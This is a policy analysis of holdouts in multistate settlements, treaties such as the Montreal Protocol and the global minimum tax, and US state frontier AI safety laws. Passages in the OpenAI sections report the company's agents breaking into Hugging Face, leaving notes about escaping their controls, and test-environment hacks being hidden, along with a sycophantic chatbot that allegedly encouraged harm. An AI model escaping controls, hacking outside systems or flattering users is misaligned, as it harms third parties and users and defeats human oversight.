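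About half the states opposed the early terms of Purdue Pharma's opioid settlement. In July 2021, 15 of them accepted the deal after the Sackler family, which owned Purdue, added $50 million and the company agreed to publish millions of documents. A bankruptcy judge then approved a plan that required the Sacklers to pay about $4.3 billion and shielded them from civil lawsuits over opioids. Eight states and the District of Columbia still refused and appealed. In December 2021, a district judge ruled that the bankruptcy court had no power to grant the family that protection.

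The Sacklers then offered between $1.175 billion and $1.675 billion more if the nine would drop their objections, and the nine did so in March 2022. About $277 million of the increase went to the nine, and the rest was for creditors more widely. The objectors gained the most relative to their size, but their refusal also benefited states that had accepted the lower offer.

A federal appeals court approved the plan in 2023. The US Trustee, a Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, had never accepted the plan and appealed to the Supreme Court. In June 2024, the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that a bankruptcy plan cannot cancel claims against people who are not themselves bankrupt unless the claimholders consent. The ruling did not prevent agreements that creditors accept voluntarily.

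The Supreme Court's 2024 ruling on Purdue Pharma's bankruptcy plan might have ended the deal, because the Sacklers could no longer buy protection from all lawsuits. But the parties negotiated a new plan worth about $7.4 billion, with roughly $6.5 billion from the family. All 55 eligible attorneys general of states and territories had signed by June 2025, and a judge approved it that November. A creditor who does not consent can still sue the Sacklers. The family therefore paid more than it would have in 2021 and got less protection, but people harmed by opioids waited four years longer for the money.

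### Google and Microsoft

In November 2022, Google agreed to pay 40 states $391.5 million, less than $2 per resident, for misleading people about how it tracked their location. Arizona had sued on its own in 2020 over similar conduct and settled for $85 million, more than $11 per resident, a month before the group did. Texas also sued alone and announced a $1.375 billion settlement in May 2025. The state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, noted that this was almost a billion dollars more than 40 states had obtained together.

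That comparison overstates what Texas gained by acting alone, because its settlement also covered Google's "Incognito" browsing mode and its collection of voiceprints and face scans. Texas has a biometric privacy law with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, and few states have anything similar. According to Klibanoff, Meta had already paid Texas $1.4 billion in 2024 over biometric data. Arizona is better evidence that a state could get more from Google by acting alone, because it sued over location tracking, as the other states did.

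The states that held out against Microsoft did worse. The federal government and a group of states had won a ruling that the company illegally protected its Windows monopoly. In November 2001, the Justice Department agreed to a settlement that limited Microsoft's conduct, and nine states accepted it. Nine others and the District of Columbia asked the judge for much tougher restrictions. A year later, she approved the federal settlement with small changes and rejected most of what the holdouts wanted. Only Massachusetts pursued its appeal to the end, and it lost in 2004.

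The holdouts did gain something by being able to act separately in the case. When the restrictions were about to expire, a group of states asked for a five-year extension because Microsoft had been slow to supply technical documents to competitors. The Justice Department did not support the request, but in January 2008 the judge granted a two-year extension.

### When staying out pays

The states that gained most could put pressure on the company without the group, Texas through its biometric law and New Mexico through a jury. The holdouts in the Microsoft case relied on the same evidence as the states that had settled, and the judge hearing their case was also deciding whether the settlement was good enough. Once she found that it was, they had little bargaining power left.

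A state that sues alone can also win at trial and then lose the award on appeal. Oklahoma won $465 million from Johnson & Johnson in 2019, in the first state opioid case to reach a verdict, but the state's supreme court threw out the whole award two years later. A settlement pays less than a good verdict partly because it removes that risk. Attorneys general also tend to publicise how their result compares with the group's when the comparison favours them, so judging by press releases would make going alone look better than it is.

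Holdouts improve the deal for everyone when they can block it and the defendant has to put more into a common fund to win them over. The nine objectors to the Purdue plan could do this because their appeal threatened the protection that the Sacklers were paying for. Washington's refusal did not threaten the distributors' deal, and the extra money went to Washington. If ten more states had also refused, the distributors might have raised their offer or walked away.

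In nearly all of these cases, the holdouts wanted stricter terms or more money, whereas a jurisdiction that stays out of an AI agreement in order to attract developers wants looser terms. The record of state lawsuits is therefore more useful for dealing with objectors who think a deal is too weak than for dealing with free riders. Multistate actions do have free riders, but they are easier to miss because they leave other states to investigate and sue, then benefit when the company changes its product.

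### Attorneys general turn to OpenAI

State attorneys general have acted against AI companies mostly without AI-specific laws. PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) describes how they use older rules on deceptive marketing, privacy and professional licences. Every state has these laws in some form, so an attorney general does not need to wait for the legislature to pass an AI law.

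Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over harm to children, and in September it asked the court to bar the company from developing new models. In August, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, opened an inquiry. *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reports that the attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all its records of the breach, including notes that its agent had left itself about escaping its controls.

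Joining the inquiry did not prevent a state from acting alone. Alabama was one of the 15 states that demanded records from OpenAI (Knowles, 2026, *AG Marshall joins 15-state demand for OpenAI records*). Less than three weeks later, the Alabama Attorney General's Office announced a separate investigation of the company and its chief executive (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

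On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they all allege that OpenAI made its chatbot too agreeable and too humanlike so that people would trust it and keep using it, and that it misled them about the dangers. The states also allege that ChatGPT can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourage people to hurt themselves or others.

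The suits also extend to frontier safety. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, a column for a privacy professionals' association, lists Arizona's claims, including that OpenAI deceived consumers by failing to secure its test environments and hiding the hacking incidents that followed. This makes a laboratory safety failure a consumer protection case, though the state will still have to show that the company misled its customers about it.

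OpenAI replied that no system is perfect and pointed to its protections for teenagers (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*). Its spokesman also offered to work with states on industry-wide policies, Xinhua reported.

### Why eight states filed eight lawsuits

The attorneys general coordinated their suits, but each filed in their own state's courts. Zweifel-Keegan explains that they want local juries to hear the cases. A joint federal case would probably have gone to one judge in one city, as the case against Meta did. Companies often try to move state lawsuits to federal court, but when a state sues under its own law, a company generally cannot move the case just because it is based elsewhere.

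Separate suits also let each state use its strongest law. Arkansas added claims for negligence, public nuisance and violations of a children's online privacy statute. Montana's privacy law restricts design features that keep minors online longer, and Iowa is seeking the higher penalties its law allows for harm to older people.

Another advantage of separate lawsuits is that a defeat in one state does not bind the others. If OpenAI wins in Kansas, Nebraska can still go ahead because it took no part in that case, but if OpenAI loses, some other courts may not let it argue the same point again. The states have to pay for eight sets of lawyers and experts, but they can share evidence and already rely on many of the same chat logs and whistleblower accounts.

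A joint settlement is still possible later. In the Meta case, the states that had filed their own suits were among those that did best when everyone settled. OpenAI may also prefer one agreement to eight trials. If so, other states will have to decide whether to join.

### How one court's order could reach the whole country

The states are asking for penalties and injunctions, which are court orders to do or stop doing something. Most of the injunctions would change ChatGPT itself, for instance by strengthening protections for its users. Xinhua reports that some of the states also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. Zweifel-Keegan says some of the orders could halt advanced AI testing until the company meets specific safeguards.

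OpenAI could limit many of the product changes to one state, for example by checking users' locations and applying an Iowa time limit only in Iowa. But it doesn't train a separate model for each state. If a judge in Des Moines ordered OpenAI not to train or test a certain kind of model, the company would have to stop everywhere or risk punishment for contempt. Users in Texas or France would then not get the model either, although neither government had asked for the order.

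The number of suits makes such an order more likely. If each of the eight courts had a one-in-five chance of issuing one and decided independently, the chance of at least one order would be about 83%. The real figure would be lower because the courts will hear similar evidence and arguments, so a weakness in one case is likely to appear in the others. But OpenAI still has to defeat the request in every court, because supporters of a halt need only one order that survives an appeal.

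An appeal would probably succeed against the broadest orders. The US Supreme Court has held that a state may not punish a company for conduct in other states that was lawful there. In 2023, it let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs even though nearly all the farms were in other states, but that law applied only to meat sold in California. An order against training a model in another state would go further, since the model might never reach anyone in Iowa. The court's 2025 decision against nationwide injunctions does not settle the matter, because it concerned federal judges' orders that protected people who had not sued.

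A narrower order could still have a wide effect. A judge might bar OpenAI from offering Iowans any model that had not passed a particular test. The company could withdraw from Iowa, but if Florida and Arizona imposed the same condition, it would probably test the model once and sell it everywhere. States that never sued would get a safer or slower product without having a say.

### Who signed the letter to Congress, and who sued

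The 26 attorneys general who wrote to Congress on 24 September wanted federal rules as well as lawsuits. ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026) reports that they called for federal oversight of safety testing, international cooperation on the pace of AI development, and freeing company leaders from pressure to maximise profit. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026) adds that they want full authority to enforce any federal rules themselves. With that power, an attorney general could act against a developer even if the federal government chose not to.

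Of the eight states that sued OpenAI three weeks later, only Arizona had signed the letter. Florida had not signed, but it had already asked a court for the most drastic order of all. Party explains some of the division. Zweifel-Keegan notes that Republicans lead every office in the August inquiry and all but one that sued in October, while most of the letter's signatories are Democrats. Judging states by their signatures alone would have wrongly classed Iowa as unwilling to act on frontier AI, because it was leading an investigation and about to file a lawsuit.

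## How have treaties made it costly to stay outside?

Under article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (United Nations, 1980), a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for an outside state without that state's consent. Article 35 adds that the outside state must accept any obligation expressly and in writing. But a treaty can require its own members to treat outsiders differently. Members can refuse to trade with a holdout or tax its companies, and they need nobody's permission to do so within their own borders.

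### The Montreal Protocol's trade ban

In the 1970s, chemists found that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in fridges, spray cans and foam, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet radiation. In September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to halve their CFC use by the end of the 1990s. The treaty had a minimum participation condition: it could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption. It therefore could not start without most of the big users, but it could start without many of the small ones. It took effect on schedule in January 1989.

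A country outside the treaty could have kept making CFCs and sold them, or fridges containing them, to everyone else. Members closed off this trade in steps. Under the provision's current text, in the UN Environment Programme's *Article 4*, they had to stop importing the original controlled chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. Members later banned imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as air conditioners and fire extinguishers. The treaty also told members to consider banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them. In 1993 they decided that this was not feasible, since a circuit board cleaned with a CFC solvent looks like any other to a customs officer.

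The first version of the export rule was milder. The 1987 text, printed in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989), defined a country's consumption as its production plus imports minus exports. A country that made 100 tonnes and exported 20 counted as using 80. From 1993, it would no longer have been able to subtract exports to non-members, so selling those 20 tonnes to a non-member would have left 20 tonnes less for users at home. Members replaced this rule with the outright ban in 1990, before it had taken effect.

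Article 4 also exempts a non-member from the trade ban if the members find that it fully complies with the treaty's limits and it has reported its data. A government that objects to joining but not to phasing out CFCs can therefore avoid the penalty. Two-thirds of the members can tighten the limits on a chemical already in the treaty, and the new limits bind even members that object, because each country accepted that voting rule when it joined. The rule resembles a collective action clause in a bond. Adding a new chemical requires each country's fresh consent, but under article 4 a country that withholds it counts as a non-member for trade in that chemical.

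### Money for India and China

Neither India nor China signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Both expected hundreds of millions of families to buy their first fridge, and rich countries had caused nearly all the damage to the ozone layer so far. The treaty already gave developing countries with low consumption ten extra years to comply. In London in 1990, members added a fund to pay the extra cost of replacing ozone-depleting chemicals. They promised $160 million for the first three years and up to $80 million more if India and China joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

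By 2009, every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty. No other environmental treaty had been ratified so widely, and people still disagree about why this one was.

The economist Scott Barrett, whose model of small coalitions appeared earlier, gives much of the credit to the trade ban. For example, South Korea exported cars and appliances to countries that had joined, and joined in 1992, shortly before the ban on products began. Taiwan could not join, because most governments do not recognise it as a state, but it cut its CFC use anyway to protect its exports. Neither had much to gain by waiting for money. The ban was less of a threat to India and China, which made CFCs mainly for domestic use, and they openly asked for payment.

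A third explanation is that the benefits of giving up CFCs far exceeded the costs. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that the protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits over more than a century, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if the United States had acted alone, the benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion. A country facing such figures has no reason to free-ride. DuPont, the largest producer, had substitutes to sell and announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs.

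Cheap substitutes probably explain why the richest countries cut their use of CFCs, which some had started doing before the treaty. They explain less about why a poorer country would do so if it had old factories and dark-skinned citizens, who face a much lower risk of skin cancer. In 1987, no one knew how cheap the substitutes would become. The treaty helped lower their price, because companies could build plants for new refrigerants knowing there would be a market. The ban, the fund and the substitutes all arrived within about five years, so we can't use the dates to separate their effects.

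In 2016, members agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to amend the treaty to reduce hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs but warm the climate. More than 150 countries have already ratified the amendment, although its ban on trade with non-members does not start until 2033. A treaty can evidently attract many countries before its trade ban takes effect. This doesn't show that the ban is unnecessary, because governments know it is coming and the fund pays for these reductions too.

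Some members of the Montreal Protocol also failed to enforce it. Russia admitted in 1995 that it would miss the deadline for ending CFC production. The other members restricted its exports, and donors paid to close its factories, which stopped producing CFCs in 2000. In 2018, scientists reported that air samples showed emissions of one CFC had been rising for several years, revealing a violation that official reports had missed. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after Chinese inspectors acted.

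### Chemicals that outsiders cannot buy

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997 and bans making, keeping and using chemical weapons. Many of the ingredients also have peaceful uses, so the treaty sorts chemicals into lists, called schedules, and restricts trade with non-members depending on the schedule.

| List | Example | Trade with non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | Banned from 1997 |
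| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in mustard gas | Banned from 2000 |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics and as a First World War gas | Exports allowed with a government certificate of peaceful use |

The three-year delay for Schedule 2 gave governments time to join before the ban affected their industries. Members also exempted mixtures containing small amounts of a Schedule 2 chemical and consumer goods packaged for sale. These exceptions and the light restrictions on Schedule 3 chemicals kept the burden on members low, but they also left most of an outsider's chemical industry unaffected.

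American ratification came closest to testing the threat. The main US chemical industry association warned senators that staying out could cost up to $600 million a year in exports, roughly 1% of the industry's total. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, five days before it took effect. The possible loss of exports gave companies a reason to lobby for the treaty, even though it would open their plants to inspectors. But Congress had already ordered the destruction of the country's chemical weapons in 1985, so the United States had little to lose by agreeing to give them up.

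Membership in the Chemical Weapons Convention rose from 87 countries when it took effect to about 140 by the end of 2000 and 193 in 2025. Countries kept joining for years after the ban on trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members began, which suggests that diplomacy and help with drafting laws mattered at least as much as the loss of trade. Most of these countries had no chemical weapons and did not want any.

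In 2025, the states outside the Chemical Weapons Convention were Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan. Israel signed in 1993 but never ratified. Egypt has refused to join while Israel stays outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it is bargaining over a different agreement. North Korea denies having chemical weapons, though South Korea estimates that it has thousands of tonnes. A government that thinks such weapons protect it from invasion will not give them up for easier access to industrial chemicals, such as those used in ink.

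Syria stayed outside the Chemical Weapons Convention until 2013, when a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. The threat brought Syria into the treaty within weeks. A ban on trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members had failed to do this in 13 years. But international investigators later found that Syrian government forces had kept using sarin and chlorine in violation of the treaty, and members suspended the country's voting rights in 2021.

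The ban is also meant to stop factories in member countries from supplying non-members with the ingredients for mustard gas. Such supply is illegal whether or not the refusal brings a non-member's government closer to joining.

### Collecting the tax that a holdout leaves

Governments compete for multinational companies by cutting taxes on profits. In 2021, more than 135 governments agreed on a minimum tax, called Pillar Two. A multinational group with revenue above €750 million would pay at least 15% on its profits in each country where it operates. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, hosts the talks.

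No government has to adopt the tax. But OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2026) explains that those in the agreement accept that others may apply the rules to their companies. Suppose a group earns $100 million on an island with no profits tax, so that $15 million is owing. Leaving aside an allowance for payroll and buildings, governments have a chance to collect it in this order:

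1. The island, if it has its own top-up tax.
2. The country where the group has its headquarters.
3. Other countries where the group has staff and property, under a backstop called the undertaxed profits rule.

Under the backstop, the countries that apply it divide the whole bill, half in proportion to the company's employees in each country and half in proportion to the value of its physical assets there. If only Germany and France apply it, and Germany has three-quarters of the relevant employees and half the assets, Germany collects about $9.4 million and France about $5.6 million. According to the ATAF, a forum of African tax authorities, countries collect the money by denying the company deductions or making an equivalent adjustment.

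This penalty on outsiders does not need many members to work, unlike the loss of market access in the example of the ten jurisdictions, because one member could in principle collect the full $15 million from a group that operates there. A government that refuses to tax its companies saves them no money and sends the revenue abroad. Members also profit from the penalty, whereas a trade ban usually costs them something.

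Low-tax islands responded as the design intended, by introducing their own top-up taxes, since someone else would otherwise collect the $15 million. *Has the global minimum tax survived Trump?* (2026), an analysis by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, counted 46 jurisdictions with a domestic top-up tax, including most of those with low taxes or none.

### How the United States got an exemption

The Biden administration supported the 2021 agreement, but Congress never passed a law to carry it out. In 2023 other governments accommodated the United States by delaying until at least 2026 a provision that would have let them impose extra taxes on undertaxed American multinationals. Fortune (2023) reported an estimate by the EU Tax Observatory, a research group, that this delay and other weakening of the agreement had reduced the annual revenue from a 15% tax from about $270 billion to $136 billion.

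On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump declared that the global tax deal had no force in the United States unless Congress adopted it. The White House's *The Organization for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) Global Tax Deal* (2025) also gave the Treasury 60 days to propose ways to protect American companies from taxes that foreign countries imposed beyond their own borders.

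The House of Representatives then passed a tax bill containing a retaliatory measure, section 899. EY's *G7 statement on Global Minimum Tax (Pillar Two); Canada rescinds tax* explains that it would have raised US taxes on companies and investors from countries with "unfair foreign taxes", a category that included the backstop. In the House version, the rates would have risen by five percentage points a year, up to 20 points above the normal level. The tax would have fallen on parties outside the dispute, such as European companies with American subsidiaries.

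The Group of Seven (G7), made up of the United States and six other large rich economies, conceded before the bill became law. On 28 June 2025, it accepted that American groups should be fully exempt from both the headquarters rule and the backstop, on their foreign and domestic profits (G7, 2025). It called the removal of section 899 "crucial", and the Senate's text of the same day omitted that section.

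In January 2026, all 147 jurisdictions in the wider agreement adopted the exemption. It is open to groups from any country whose own tax system achieves a minimum level of taxation at home and abroad. The text does not name the United States, but EY (2026) reported that only the American system had qualified. The exemption starts with the 2026 tax year and doesn't cover 2024 or 2025.

The American minimum tax is easier to avoid. Its rate is 14%, and it is compared with a company's average foreign tax rate instead of its rate in each country. A US group that earns $100 million in a country with a 30% tax and $100 million on a tax-free island pays 15% on average, so it owes no American top-up. A German group with the same profits would owe $15 million on its island profits.

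The exemption has one large gap, because under the agreement American companies still owe the domestic top-up taxes of countries where they operate. If the island in the example has such a tax, the American group pays the $15 million there. U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Secures Agreement to Exempt U.S.-Headquartered Companies from Biden Global Tax Plan* nevertheless presented American companies as subject only to US global minimum taxes.

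The agreement discourages an island from exempting American groups from its domestic top-up tax, even though no other country can now use the backstop against them. A domestic top-up tax loses its recognised status if it does not treat all groups alike, and other governments could then tax European groups' profits on the island themselves. The island would give up revenue from every group to benefit only the American ones. By 2029, the members must also review whether profits are moving to low-tax places without a top-up tax, and they have promised to act on any substantial risk.

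### Since the January deal

The European Commission confirmed within a week that the exemption applied under existing EU law, according to KPMG's *EC publishes notice in support of Pillar Two Side-by-Side Package*. It relied on a clause in the EU's minimum tax directive that accepts exemptions agreed at the OECD. This avoided a formal amendment, which all 27 member states would have had to vote for. *The GloBE Side-by-Side System and Its Legal Implementation in the EU*, a journal article, questions whether this approach is compatible with the EU's treaties. Britain chose to legislate, with effect from 1 January 2026 (Price 2026, *The Pillar Two Side-by-Side Safe Harbour*).

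The rest of the system has kept growing. RegFollower, a tax news service, reported in May that 50 jurisdictions, including the Bahamas and Kenya, had completed the qualification process for a domestic top-up tax. In November, Speck (2026) cited a Financial Times report in *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda expected large windfalls, despite earlier fears that multinationals would leave. Speck asks whether such places will now compete through tax incentives instead. The January deal made this easier by letting companies count some incentives as tax paid.

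Critics object to the outcome for opposite reasons. The Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, says in *EU losing 5 times Greenland’s GDP to Trump’s tax conquest* that tax avoidance by American multinationals costs the EU €14 billion a year. That figure measures existing avoidance, some of which the domestic top-up taxes should recover. ZEW, a German economic research institute, argued before the deal that the EU should suspend the rules because it was the only large economy applying them and they put its own companies at a disadvantage. Both complaints arise because exempting the largest holdout leaves members' companies bearing a cost that their main competitors can partly escape.

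### Which holdouts can a coalition press?

South Korea depended on foreign buyers for its fridges far more than they depended on it, and it had little to threaten them with. The United States, with its large market, could hurt the members of the tax agreement more than they were willing to bear. Europe's market is also large, and Bruegel argues that EU countries were big enough to apply the backstop to American companies, and that the EU could have cited its unanimity rule as a reason not to change its law. The EU gave way because governments feared retaliation. Section 899 would have targeted countries individually, so each could hope to escape by softening its own position, whereas resisting required them all to hold firm together.

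The cost of a penalty to the members who impose it also matters, but the tax case shows that a penalty can fail even when it would earn them money. The backstop would have raised revenue for Germany and France, but after the American threat they had to weigh that revenue against the possible losses of every German or French investor with income from the United States. The CFC ban was easier to sustain because it protected members' own makers of substitutes from cheap competition, and no large holdout retaliated. A ban on plastics would be harder to sustain because so many products contain them. *Non-party trade provisions in multilateral environmental agreements* urges negotiators of a plastics treaty to consider refusing all plastic materials and products from non-members, which would raise costs for many manufacturers inside the coalition.

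A weak holdout may be just as hard to pressure into joining as a strong one if it cares enough about what the treaty forbids. North Korea could not retaliate with trade measures, yet it has not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Members do not have to accommodate such a government and can keep denying it supplies, but if the danger comes from its stockpile, isolation will not remove that danger.

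Coalitions can accommodate outsiders on more or less generous terms. The Montreal Protocol exempts an outsider that meets the same limits as members, so a country gains no practical advantage by staying out. The United States got easier terms under the global minimum tax, though it has its own minimum tax and its companies still face domestic top-up taxes abroad. Other governments can apply for the same exemption in 2027 or 2028. If they qualify with taxes that have as many gaps as the American one, fewer multinationals will face the backstop, and low-tax islands will have less reason to keep their top-up taxes.

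## Can a few US states set frontier AI rules while the others hold out?

The United States won an exemption from the global minimum tax partly because of its large market. Market size gives some states similar leverage over AI developers. California, New York and Illinois have frontier AI laws that cover every large American developer, even though the other 47 states have nothing comparable. The federal government is a greater threat to these laws than the holdout states are, because only it can override them.

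### Three laws from one template

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow on 1 January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), all three share a core template, including California's thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue for the heaviest duties.

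The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires a large developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses catastrophic risks, protects its models from theft and responds to incidents. With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without real human supervision, or escaping its developer's control.

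Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York requires identical frameworks and model reports and defines catastrophic risk in the same way. The differences lie mostly in deadlines, audits and enforcement:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Deadline to report a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
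| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Highest fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Financial regulator and attorney general | Attorney general |

New York's law initially differed more from California's SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul found the original bill too unspecific and signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to change it. Amendments in March 2026 brought it close to SB 53, but *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the state kept its 72-hour deadline. AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act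 Does* lists the fines. The state's financial regulator can write further rules, so New York could move away from California again without another legislative vote.

Illinois went furthest on audits. According to CSIS, legislators in California and New York put mandatory outside review into their bills and later removed it, in New York after fierce opposition. Illinois kept it, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls Illinois the first state to require such audits every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as it stood before final passage, bars the auditor from having a financial interest in the developer and requires the developer to publish a redacted copy of the report. The auditor checks whether the company has followed the law and its own framework, not whether its model is safe.

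The gap between 15 days and 72 hours may matter less than it seems, because California and Illinois define a critical incident narrowly. Model theft or loss of control counts only if it leads to death or injury. Deception by a model counts only if it subverts the developer's controls and materially increases catastrophic risk. Most of the break-ins that developers disclosed in 2026 hurt nobody, so the companies probably did not have to report them under either deadline. The fines are also small, since a million dollars is at most 0.2% of a covered developer's yearly revenue.

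### What the other 47 states get for nothing

California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a large enough model, wherever they are. A court can enforce the law only if the company has some connection to the state, but doing business with Californians will usually be enough. Illinois makes the connection explicit. Under the bill's text before final passage, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly in Illinois from 2027 unless it files a disclosure statement and pays its share of the state's administrative costs. A company that fails to file owes $1,000 a day. In New York, according to Alston & Bird, the financial regulator now oversees large AI developers operating in the state, including those outside finance.

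To avoid all three laws, a developer would have to give up about 72 million potential users, more than a fifth of the American population. Several developers would also have to move their headquarters out of California. Publishing a framework costs far less than losing those users or moving a headquarters.

This is why three states can achieve more here than three of the ten jurisdictions in the earlier example. Each jurisdiction there could restrain only its own developers, so protection grew with every new member, but a disclosure law in one large state can cover the whole American industry. People in Ohio can read the same framework as people in California, and if an Illinois auditor's findings lead a company to fix a fault, Ohioans get the improved model too. Ohio is a free rider, because it pays no staff to read the reports and fights no lawsuits over the law, but its absence barely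 weakens the rule.

Developers send confidential incident reports and internal risk summaries to California's emergency services office. Ohio has no right to see them, and California's public records law does not cover them. California may share the incident reports with the federal government or appropriate state agencies. Ohio's attorney general also cannot enforce SB 53, although he could still sue a developer under Ohio's consumer protection law.

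Having three laws gives some protection if one state doesn't enforce its own. If California's attorney general ignored a false statement about a model's risks, officials in New York or Illinois might be able to act under their own versions of the same duty. But unlike the states in the tobacco settlement, none of the three loses money by neglecting its law.

### What the laws' sponsors want now

None of the three laws limits how quickly a company may develop more powerful models. In September 2026, five of the legislators behind them called on all frontier developers to set such limits themselves by immediately creating a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). The developers would negotiate the framework together, and third parties would be able to verify compliance. The legislators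 cited that year's hacking incidents and wanted the companies to coordinate until progress on safety had clearly overtaken the race for capability.

The legislators went to the companies because they thought AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. They did not offer this as a substitute for legislation. But a voluntary pact among developers would have the weaknesses of any small coalition. A company that stayed out could win customers while its rivals waited, and the statement proposed no penalty for staying out. Companies that agreed to slow down together might also face antitrust claims, which the legislators did not discuss.

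SB 53 could make such a promise slightly firmer. The law requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so California could fine a company that wrote a pacing commitment into its framework and then broke it. The company could avoid the fine by removing the commitment first, but it would have to publish the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days, which would make its withdrawal public.

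### May one state make rules for a model that everyone uses?

The US Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states. Courts have inferred that states may not interfere too much with that commerce even when Congress has not acted, a doctrine known as the dormant commerce clause. Courts may strike down a state law if it discriminates against out-of-state businesses, burdens interstate trade far more than it benefits the state, or tries to control business that takes place entirely outside the state. Discrimination would be hard to show for SB 53, since many of the companies it covers are Californian.

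The leading case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, the 2023 decision that let California keep its ban on pork from tightly confined pigs. Farmers in other states had argued that the ban effectively regulated how they farmed. All nine justices rejected a general rule against state laws that have large practical effects elsewhere. Five voted to dismiss the case, though not all for the same reasons, while the other four would have let the farmers try to prove that the burden on trade was excessive. A company challenging an AI law that imposes higher costs might therefore still have some chance of winning.

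In *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier*, Frazier (2025), a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told a House subcommittee that the decision does not protect state rules on developing frontier models. He argued that the pork law did not change the product, since "a pig is a pig", whereas a model trained to meet one state's requirements will differ from one trained to meet another's. A developer cannot do 50 training runs that each last months, so one state's demands would determine what everybody gets. People elsewhere would live under rules made by legislators they cannot vote out. Frazier would let states regulate how people use AI within their borders and leave the development of frontier models to Congress.

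This objection is serious against a law that dictates how to train a model or blocks its release, but much weaker against the three laws that now exist. A developer can publish one framework that complies with all of them, and a report filed within 72 hours also meets a 15-day deadline. None of the laws requires a separate training run. They can delay a model indirectly, since a company must keep its promises about testing, but the company chooses what to promise. Frazier testified eleven days before California's governor signed SB 53, and he was mainly criticising proposals then before state legislatures.

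Rubenstein (2025), in *Federalism & Algorithms*, defends a broader role for the states. He argues that most AI rules will fall within a state's ordinary authority to protect its residents' health and safety. He also argues that the Constitution does not require regulation to be efficient, so the inconvenience of complying with several laws does not by itself make them invalid.

No court seems to have considered the question for the frontier laws, because nobody appears to have sued over them. The developer xAI included a commerce claim in its suit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. Colorado has since repealed that law, so the case is unlikely to settle much. Jenner & Block also report that xAI sued over a California law requiring developers to disclose information about their training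 data. A district judge refused to suspend the law, and xAI appealed. That appeal may be more relevant to SB 53, which also depends on disclosure. In the Colorado case, xAI argued that the state was compelling its speech, and a developer could make the same argument against a mandatory framework.

### A holdout that can overrule the others

A state without an AI law doesn't prevent other states from having one. The federal government has also declined to pass general rules for frontier AI, but it can override state AI laws.

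The federal government can preempt state AI laws only through valid federal law; as Rubenstein notes, the absence of federal law is not enough. Republicans in Congress have tried to do this without setting federal rules in place of the state ones. In 2025, they put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill, but the Senate removed it by a vote of 99 to 1. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported another attempt that November, which also failed.

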